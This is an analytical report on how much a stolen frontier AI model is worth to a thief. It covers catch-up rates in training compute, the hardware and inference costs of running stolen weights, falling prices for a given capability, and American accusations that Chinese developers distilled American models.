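Two to five months therefore seems a reasonable allowance for a capable rival that stole an internal model in 2026, and the allowance should rise as models get better at research. A thief further behind could gain much more. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, said in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That gain seems too large for a rival ten months behind, but it is plausible for a country with no serious AI developer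 of its own, if it has the chips and researchers to use the copy.

### Weights against training methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that protecting training methods was more urgent than protecting the models themselves. In the essay *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not do much for China. The methods developers were then working out would go into much stronger systems years later, so a thief who took them early could train those systems itself.

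He expected such secrets to be worth as much to a rival as having 10 to 100 times the compute. He based this on a trend of better algorithms cutting the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. At that rate, a rival needs ten times the compute if its methods are two years old and a hundred times if they are four years old. For comparison, he estimated that American chip export controls increase Chinese developers' compute costs perhaps threefold.

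In his account, the order reverses once a model can automate AI research. A thief who is behind on methods can then use the stolen model to look for them. He most feared the theft of such a model just before AI research began to accelerate sharply. He thought that even if the United States stayed ahead, its lead might shrink from a year or two to a month or two, leaving no time to deal with the dangers of very powerful AI.

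The first half of this argument depends on how far behind the thief is. Aschenbrenner expected American developers to be years ahead by default if they kept their secrets, but open-weight developers have matched leading models in seven to eight months. If old methods explained that whole delay, a follower using them would need about twice as much compute at Aschenbrenner's own rate of progress, far less than ten times as much. The secrets may have leaked, or other developers may have found them independently. Either way, his range now looks too high for the closest followers, though it may be right for someone starting years behind. A breakthrough that nobody else has found would also be worth more than the trend suggests.

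Methods are useful only to a thief that can afford to train models. A criminal group would want the weights instead.

In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, listed what developers mean by algorithmic secrets: the model's architecture, the sequence of training steps, practical know-how and new research ideas. A thief can recover little of this from the weights beyond the architecture, because the weights are the result of the training steps and contain no record of them.

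Even working out the architecture may take a thief some effort. In an informal forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor pointed out that a weights file lists the blocks of numbers and their sizes, often with helpful names. Another guessed that reconstructing a working model could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the developer had used. This contributor added that outsiders needed a fair amount of effort to get Google's Gemma working properly, even with a paper describing it and some faulty code. These are guesses by people with no inside knowledge, and the enormous range probably reflects real uncertainty. A thief who reached the weights has probably taken some of the code too, so a few weeks' delay is a better allowance than months.

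Banerjee adds an exception. If a developer has trained a model on its own internal documents, the thief might extract secrets by asking it questions. A commenter on his post doubted this because current models don't seem to contain information about how their developers trained them. The objection is fair for models sold to the public, but less so for an internal research assistant, which would be more useful to its developer with that information.

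The thefts Toner describes were of methods, hardware designs and data. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding copied large volumes of confidential material from Google, much of it about its AI chips. His conviction in January 2026 was the first on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Controls on large outgoing transfers do little to protect methods, because a secret method may fit in a sentence or two and researchers take such secrets with them when they change jobs.

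### Finding the chips to run it

Running a model requires loading it onto accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. The memory this takes is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Kimi K2.5, for example, has 1.04 trillion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights take up 2.08 terabytes. Holders often store the weights less precisely to save space, which can reduce quality.

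The table adds a quarter for working memory, which holds data such as the text the model is processing, and assumes accelerator chips with either 80 or 192 gigabytes of memory. The number of chips is the total memory needed divided by the memory per chip, rounded up.

| Bytes per parameter | Weights alone | With working memory | 80 GB accelerators | 192 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.08 TB | 2.6 TB | 33 | 14 |
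| 1 | 1.04 TB | 1.3 TB | 17 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 TB | 0.65 TB | 9 | 4 |

One copy at one byte per parameter therefore fits on a single server with eight of the larger chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. A small company or a moderately successful criminal group could afford this. A leading closed model might be several times larger, and the rent would rise in proportion.

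Running thousands of copies doesn't take thousands of times as many chips as running one, because one loaded set of weights can serve many jobs at once. The eight chips have 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, and almost 500 remain once the weights are loaded. If each job needs 10 gigabytes of working memory, about 50 can run at once. The 10 gigabytes is another assumption, and the real amount varies with the length of the job. Five thousand simultaneous jobs would need 100 servers, or 800 chips, at about $1.75 million a month. Memory is a bigger obstacle than computation, since K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token. The real speed would depend on the chips and on the thief's skill in setting them up.

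A state or a large company could easily pay for this. A criminal group might afford it briefly, but it would have to persuade a cloud provider to rent it 800 chips without asking what they were for. For most thieves, the need for chips limits how widely they can use the model but does not prevent them from using it.

### When answers take more computing

These costs rise if good performance requires the model to generate much more text for each task. Ord argued in February 2025 that this trend would make stolen weights less valuable. He offered a rule of thumb that counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training:

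effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If training compute stays at the level of GPT-4 while developers use a hundred times as much inference per task, the model performs as if it had been trained with 10^1.4, or about 25, times the compute. But training the weights took no more compute than before. A thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which is falling anyway, and still has to pay for all the inference. If the thief uses the model as widely as leading models are used, inference will be by far the largest cost. A fixed number of chips can also do only a hundredth as many tasks, so the 800 chips above would handle the equivalent of 50 jobs instead of 5,000.

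By October 2025 Ord had become more cautious. In a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that the value of securing weights would fall "somewhat", and moved the imagined plateau in training up to the level of GPT-5. He also noted that extra inference often stops helping after a few orders of magnitude.

The argument is weaker to the extent that progress still goes into the weights. Epoch's comparison of two Claude models suggests that roughly half of the gain from reasoning came from training and half from letting the model run for longer. If a tenfold gain is split evenly, each accounts for about a threefold gain. A thief gets the gain from training along with the weights, but has to pay for the longer runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned for longer, so a threefold gain is also less than Ord's rule predicts for that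 increase. This comparison rests on one model family and on Epoch's guess about how the two models were related, but it suggests that inference costs remove only part of a stolen model's value.

Ord's revision contains another reply, which matters more for misuse. An attacker who wants help with a single task, such as finding information about a chemical or biological weapon, doesn't need to run the model widely. Take a task that normally costs $1 and make it a hundred times as expensive. A company with a million tasks a day now faces a daily bill of $100 million, whereas the attacker pays $100. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average cost of one success is

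c / p

With c = $100 and a 1% chance of success, the formula gives $10,000. It assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and start again cleanly after a failure. Wei and colleagues point out that computer systems often prevent this, for example by locking an account after several wrong attempts. If a failure alerts the defenders, extra inference gives the attacker fewer useful attempts.

Heavier inference also makes a theft less necessary, because an attacker may get what it wants by running a weaker, freely downloadable model for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that, according to DeepSeek's own figures, outscored the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. On tasks like these, the free-match date comes earlier than the index suggests for someone willing to pay two or three times as much per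 task.

Higher running costs should therefore lower the estimate a lot for a thief who wants to sell access or equip a whole economy, but very little for one who needs only a few successes. The reason to lower the estimate for the second kind of thief is that a free model might be good enough.

### Missing updates and the risk of exposure

The holder of a stolen model gets none of the developer's later fixes, new tools or fresher training data. The index already includes most of this loss. When the developer releases an improved model, the top score rises, and that rise is part of the 14 points a year by which a stolen copy falls behind. Subtracting more for missed updates would count them twice. Only improvements that benchmarks never measure, such as better reliability or customer support, need a separate deduction, and these matter mainly to someone selling access.

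This could change if models begin to learn continuously while in use. Goemans and colleagues explain that current language models are largely static because training them on new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. If developers solved that problem, their own copies would keep learning from customers after a theft, while the stolen copy would learn only from the tasks the thief gave it. The stolen copy would then fall behind between releases as well as at each new release.

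The risk of identification depends on whether outsiders can use the model. Banerjee's hidden passphrase works only if the developer can type it in, so the developer could catch a thief who published the weights or sold access to them, but not an intelligence service that ran the model on its own closed network. The risk of exposure therefore removes much of the model's resale value, which was already doubtful, but almost none of its value for private use.

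A thief could get all the advantage that stolen weights offer long before a court reaches a verdict. Ding took Google's files in 2022 and 2023 and was convicted in January 2026. The median leading model had a free equivalent within eight months of its release.

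## Estimating how fast the cost of matching a model falls

A developer can train its own model to match a stolen one instead of waiting for a free release, and this training takes less computing every year.

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If one developer first reaches a certain score with 10^25 operations, and another reaches it a year later with 10^24, the catch-up rate for that year is 10. It measures the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, but in operations instead of dollars.

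Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for both the fall in the cost of matching a model and the efficiency gain at the frontier, so the two are easy to confuse. The frontier gain is how much further the leading developers could get with better methods and the same compute, so it matters for predicting how good the best models will become. The two rates would be equal if everyone had the same methods and each new method saved the same proportion of compute at every level of capability. In practice, followers have some advantages, since they know the goal is attainable, can often read how someone else reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. But extra compute may bring diminishing returns at the frontier, which would make better methods more valuable to the leaders than to anyone else.

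The spread of a capability depends on the catch-up rate rather than the frontier gain, because the catch-up rate determines what a follower has to spend. It is also easier to measure. Release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute are enough to calculate it, whereas the frontier gain depends on how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave it.

### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

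Hernandez and Brown made an early measurement of this kind at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. That is an average catch-up rate of about 1.7 times per year.

For language models, the most direct estimate is MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The post combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time was an average of ten benchmarks. The method has four steps:

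1. Choose a score, such as 30.
2. List the models that reached it in order of release, and keep only those that used less training compute than every earlier one.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against the release date and fit a straight line.
4. Do the same for other scores and combine the slopes.

If compute on the fitted line falls by m orders of magnitude a year, then

catch-up rate = 10^m

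At a score of 30, for example, 31 models qualified, and five of them set a new low for compute between December 2024 and September 2025. The line through those five falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, so the catch-up rate is about 17. These are the results for all the scores with enough models to fit a line:

| Score reached | Models that set a new low for compute | Catch-up rate | Weight in the average |
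|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26 | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The median slope gives a catch-up rate of 16. MIRI also took an average of the slopes, with weights it chose by judgement, and got 57, which the title rounds up to 60. That average depends heavily on one row, the score of 45. Without that row, the same calculation gives about 25, so the median is the safer estimate. The post's final estimate, which also takes other research into account, is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

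As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter in use and each token of training data. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for post-training, this comes to

1.1 × 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 operations

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after the earlier model, took about 7.8 × 10^23 operations to train and did better on the benchmarks. It needed about one-eleventh of the computation, which is equivalent to a 46-fold reduction per year. But the author chose this pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their date, so the comparison shows that such a rate is possible, not that it is typical.

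### Outliers, flattering scores and longer answers

A rate of 30,000 a year can't be an accurate measure of how fast methods improve. The line at a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for what it could do, so the drop doesn't mean that training became ten times more efficient in a week.

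A critic commenting on the post thought that two such models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for most of the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted figure fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that the objection had been wrong. The critic also suggested giving separate rates for catching up with wasteful and efficient models, which still seems sensible. A thief would probably aim for the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the slower rate may suit those better.

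The compute estimates introduce another bias. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The method then picks the lowest estimate at each date, and when estimates are noisy, the lowest is often too low. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200 because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models. With only the most reliable estimates, the median is 13 and the weighted figure is 47. With all the estimates, including the rough ones, the median rises to 70.

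Some models are missing. OpenAI's o1 was left out because there was no good estimate of its compute. It would have been the first model in Grok 3's range and may well have used less compute. Including it would have made that line less steep. The critic thought such gaps would more often make the overall rate look too low, so it isn't clear which way to correct for them.

Benchmark tuning, which probably makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are, can also inflate the catch-up rate, as can test questions that leak into training data. The author acknowledged both limitations but could not correct for them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) gives some idea of how much leaked questions can matter. It combines many benchmarks into a capability scale to study how the price of AI changes at constant quality. Six of the benchmarks that anchored the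 scale showed signs consistent with leaked questions. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it greatly reduced the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices. The estimate went from 59% a year to 32% when Zhu took each model's estimated capability at face value. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, it went from 40% to 29%, and the uncertainty was large enough to include no change. So a set of tests can rank models correctly and still exaggerate how quickly they are improving, which could also inflate a catch-up rate.

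The last objection is that cheaper training may come with more expensive use. MIRI scored each reasoning model at its highest effort setting, where it writes far more before answering. The newer of the two Qwen models was eleven times cheaper to train than the older one. But the author estimates that running the whole index on it costs about $38, eleven times the $3.40 for the older model, because it produces about seven times as many tokens.

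The author thinks this matters little for catastrophic misuse, because a single task usually costs little. In one study, producing a working software exploit with a language model cost about $24. In an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, running a model costs much less than hiring a person for the same task, and among successful tasks the ratio of the two costs doesn't rise with task length. The critic replied that running costs do matter for commercially useful work. Both can be right, because a cost per task that is small for a lone attacker can add up for a company that runs a million tasks a day, as in Ord's comparison.

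### The forecast for September 2026

The MIRI author also made a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. The author predicted that one year later, the least compute used to train a model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24.

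The critic offered a rival forecast of 3 × 10^23, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The central estimate implies a catch-up rate of about 13, so the two forecasters expected nearly the same result despite disagreeing about the method. They differed more about what the result would mean, because the critic thought the index would overstate real progress in catching up.

The forecast's date has passed, and nobody seems to have published the outcome. Current index scores can't settle it because the scale has changed. In June 2026 Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about the industry, reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored around 60. Both are far more capable than DeepSeek's model from the year before but scored lower than it did, so Artificial Analysis must have made the index harder. By 3 November the index had reached version 5.0.1, according to MindsHub's *LLM Cost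 per Task* (2026). A small model that scores well below 65 today might have passed 65 on the scale the forecast used.

Someone could still settle the question by running the ten 2025 benchmarks on the best small models of September 2026 and estimating what those models took to train. A rougher way would be to look up DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on a scale that links old and new tests, such as Epoch's, and find the cheapest model that matches it. Until someone does one of these, the forecast is not evidence for or against a rate of 20.

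### Estimates from statistical models

Other researchers have obtained lower figures by fitting an equation to all their models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted text. Their equation treats better methods as if they gave the developer a larger model and more data, and it estimates how fast this invisible bonus grows. They found that the compute needed for a given level of prediction halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. In yearly terms, the central estimate is

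2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

The widely quoted "three times a year" comes from this estimate. It leaves out post-training and covers a period that ended before reasoning models appeared.

A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to include newer models. They assumed that a model's capability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute F:

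C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they needed groups of models that differed in size but not in recipe, and they found only three, all from Meta. The average k was 0.168. They then worked out b for the other models and found that at the frontier it rose by 0.297 a year. A rise in b lets a developer reach the same C with less compute, by a factor of

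e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on which group of Meta's models one trusts. The first LLaMA models give a rate of 5 and the Llama 2 models give 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also drew lines through the cheapest models, as MIRI did later, and got a median of 10 with results from 2 to 400. They considered this method less reliable because there were so few data. MIRI's author objected that the main method takes its value of k from just twelve models. That objection seems fair, and neither method has enough data to be precise.

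A 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post reviewed these and other estimates. Its author, who had worked on some of them, gave a personal best guess of 10, including post-training.

| Estimate | What counts as matching | Catch-up rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equal error in predicting text | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, from model families | Equal capability across many benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
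| Ho and colleagues, 2025, from the cheapest models | Equal capability across many benchmarks | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, overall view | Equal score on an index of ten benchmarks | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI newsletter, overall view | The author's judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges overlap a lot, but they aren't strictly comparable because some are statistical intervals, some are personal judgements and one is the spread of results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed such a rate to model whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips or researchers. The published estimates differed by a factor of ten, and this input accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

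### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. Epoch found that reasoning training alone improved results on some tests as much as using about ten times the compute would, and a study of pre-training up to 2023 does not include that gain. The choice of test also affects the estimate. Better data can teach a model to solve maths problems without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so some gains show up in benchmark scores but not in prediction error.

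The estimated rate also depends heavily on how difficult the chosen performance level is. Epoch AI showed that for image classifiers, the estimate could change about tenfold between an easy level and a hard one. Early developers could reach an easy level with somewhat more compute, so later methods appear to have saved little. Reaching a hard level with the old methods might have taken an almost unlimited amount of compute, so the same improvements appear to have saved a great deal of it.

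Better data probably explains much of the recent speed. If methods had become 10 times more efficient each year, they would have improved about a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The Epoch AI post argues that algorithms alone are unlikely to explain such a gain, because the two models have fairly similar designs. But developers have also replaced raw web pages with text that they filter, buy from experts or generate with other models, as in distillation. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

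If data is the main reason the compute requirement is falling, total cost is falling more slowly than that requirement. To use invented figures, a developer that buys $30 million of expert data to save $50 million of compute saves only $20 million overall. Followers that can get good data cheaply will catch up at roughly the measured rate, and the rest will be slower.

The other explanation is that some methods greatly improve efficiency only when the developer has a lot of compute. The Epoch AI post describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, the scale of a large model in 2023, gives a total efficiency gain of over 20,000 times. Most of that gain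 came from the transformer and one later correction to the balance between model size and data. Developers who kept the same methods and only built bigger models would therefore have seemed to become more efficient every year.

The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the figure for large models is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a smaller study that supports the same conclusion. A team at the University of Chicago added three improvements that work at any size to a scaled-down GPT-2, and together they helped as much as using about 3.5 times the compute. From published work, the team estimated that methods that need scale give a gain of 10 to 50 times or more. One such method, multi-query attention, reduces the memory a model uses while it runs. Developers of small models had little use for it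 in 2019 because memory wasn't limiting them, but it became important as models grew. The team tested only one small model and measured only how well it predicted text.

This suggests that the cost of matching a leaked model falls fastest at first. Matching the best model of the day takes an expensive training run, and methods that need scale save the most on expensive runs. Once better methods have brought the same capability within a small budget, they save less, and further savings have to come from smaller improvements or better data.

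A catch-up rate of 10 is a reasonable working figure for the first year or two after a frontier model appears. The estimates of 16 and 20 probably include some benchmark tuning, and those of 3 and 6 probably miss some of the gains from post-training and data. The evidence is poor, so any conclusion should also hold at rates of 3 and 20. At a rate of 10, a private improvement worth ten times the compute keeps a stolen model ahead of a fixed-budget rival for one year, compared with 1.7 years at Ord's older figure of 4.

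### From operations to dollars

The price of computing falls as well, though much more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate from Epoch AI that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. As Hernandez and Brown pointed out, gains from hardware and from better methods multiply:

yearly fall in the cost of the training run = 10 × 1.3 = 13

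A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $7.7 million a year from now. It would cost $26 million with a catch-up rate of 3, and $3.8 million with a rate of 20. Uncertainty about methods is far larger than any uncertainty hardware prices are likely to add.

These sums cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, data and earlier experiments, which may not get cheaper as quickly. Pilz and colleagues note that training with a lot of compute is a difficult engineering job, so a developer that can afford the chips may still fail to train a good model.

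The cost of reproducing GPT-2 gives a rare example in actual dollars. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at $8 per chip-hour, which comes to about $43,000. Karpathy's nanochat project now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours on a single server with eight Nvidia H100s, for $73. That is a fall of about 600 times in seven years:

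600^(1/7) ≈ 2.5 times a year

The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software that uses chips more efficiently, and 8 to better data. These are rough guesses that happen to multiply to the right total, and the author says they are not an expert, but the hardware factor agrees with the 1.3 a year above. Excluding hardware, the cost fell about 100-fold, or just under twofold a year.

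This is much slower than 10 times a year partly because GPT-2 was small by today's standards, so methods that need scale could do little for it, and its level of capability is easy to match. AlexNet, at 1.7 times a year, was an easy target in the same sense. The seven-year average could also hide a faster fall at the start. The GPT-2 series is a good reason not to assume that a rate of 10 times a year will continue for long at any one level of capability. It is much weaker evidence about the first year after a frontier release, when most of a stolen model's advantage is at stake.

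The forum post is more sceptical about the training estimates in general. Its author thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer and the 2022 correction to model size, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. That figure excludes data, which the author agrees has mattered a lot. For someone judging a theft, it makes little difference whether followers catch up through algorithms or data, provided they can get both.

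### The price of using a matched model

Most people who want a capability will pay for access to a model instead of training one. The price of using a given capability is therefore a second measure of how quickly it spreads, with the advantage that sellers publish their prices.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. Some of this fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove those effects, the paper looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about threefold a year. This is similar to the old estimate for training, but it measures the cost of running a model. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more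 on its training, so neither rate can be used in place of the other.

Zhu found a much slower fall from January 2025 to July 2026, about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7), mainly because Zhu's price index covers the whole market, including models that nobody would choose on price alone. But even the cheapest capable models fell in price fairly slowly. Among models better than the January 2025 median, the lowest price per token fell 1.6-fold a year, and among those above the top-quarter threshold it fell 2.3-fold. MIRI's median estimate for the price per token up to September 2025, again from lines drawn through the cheapest models, was a 37-fold fall a year.

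The measurements cover different periods and use different tests, which accounts for some of this large gap. Another likely cause is that they start at different points. MIRI's lines begin when a score first appears, when the only seller is a leading developer with an expensive model. Zhu's capability levels were already available from several models in January 2025, so the first and steepest fall in price had already happened. If that is right, the price of a capability follows the same course as the cost of training for it.

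The fall also comes in steps. Half of the change in Zhu's index happened in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market. The index showed no fall from January to July 2026, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow for a moderate one. A forecast that spreads the yearly fall evenly over twelve months will often be wrong for individual months.

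A price per token can also be misleading, because newer models use more tokens for the same job. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhu claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling for this reason. In the revised version of November 2026, Zhu says only that the data don't establish a decline. The counts of tokens per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman (2026), who estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Zhu's series covers only 14 of the 87 models behind their trend, so it can't be used to test their result. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Emberson and Roodman are more relevant to someone looking for the cheapest model that can do a particular job, because they count all the tokens the job takes.

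Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year over the same period, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A company that always needs the best model therefore pays more each year, even though the price of last year's capability falls sharply.

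## Judging how much catching up depends on the leader's outputs

The estimates behind the working catch-up rate of 10 come from a period when followers could use the leaders' models while building their own. If followers were fast largely because they trained on those models' answers, the rate would fall once the leaders closed off access, and a stolen model would stay ahead for longer. The free-match dates may also depend on that access, because every open-weight model that matched a former leader in the table came from Moonshot, which American companies and agencies accuse of distilling American models on a large scale.

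### What a student can learn

In distillation, a model called the student trains on answers from another model, called the teacher. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the student's developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

The technique that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015 uses more than the teacher's answers. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In the 2015 method, the student learns to reproduce the whole list of probabilities. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training tries to minimise

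loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Someone who sees only the answer knows just the token w that the teacher picked, and trains the student to minimise

loss = −log q(w)

If the teacher picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the average of −log q(w) over many answers approaches the full sum. A student can therefore learn the same thing from answers alone, but it needs many more of them. Suppose the teacher gives "falls" a probability of 70%, "drops" 25% and "rises" 5%. Each answer shows only one of these words. After 20 answers to the same prompt, the standard error on the estimated probability of "rises" is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 20) ≈ 0.05, about as large as the probability. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can get all three probabilities at once.

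The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's distillation as mostly a form of synthetic data, in which developers collect a stronger model's answers over the internet and train on them. These answers are most useful when they include the reasoning the stronger model wrote to reach them. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without that reasoning (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

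A thief can use a stolen model to train its own next model, or to make a smaller one that needs fewer chips. Whoever holds the weights can run the model as often as their chips allow, record all its reasoning, and carry on after the developer has closed every account. Matching the stolen model's full lists of probabilities is easiest when both models split text into the same tokens, so a thief whose own model splits text differently would have some extra work.

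A stolen teacher model still goes out of date, whereas a company that can query a developer's service can keep switching to the best model available. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model while MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was collecting Claude's answers, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI wrote to the House's China committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that American companies had developed, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

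On 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day.

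| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, agentic reasoning |

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies distilling American models. It named the four developers in the table along with StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and K3, and said the six companies' activity went back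 to at least late 2024. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew.

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day that the accusations were baseless. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had disclosed using it extensively on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes one such case, in which the American developer Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to start the post-training of its model Inkling. But Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights, and the American complaint is about companies that take answers from closed services against their terms of use.

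The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*), and Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, objects that the advisory offered no evidence, but AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) notes that the advisory gave more detail than earlier American accusations.

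Large-scale distillation probably took place. Anthropic can see its own traffic, says it traced some accounts to named researchers, and in some cases had corroboration from other companies. Its account of how much the distillation helped deserves more caution, because Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. It argues that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so doesn't show that the controls have failed. That may be true, but Anthropic gives no measurement of it in the post.

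### What a count of exchanges leaves open

An exchange is a request and its response. The counts of exchanges aren't enough to determine how many responses a developer kept, which model it trained on them, or how much worse that model would have been without them.

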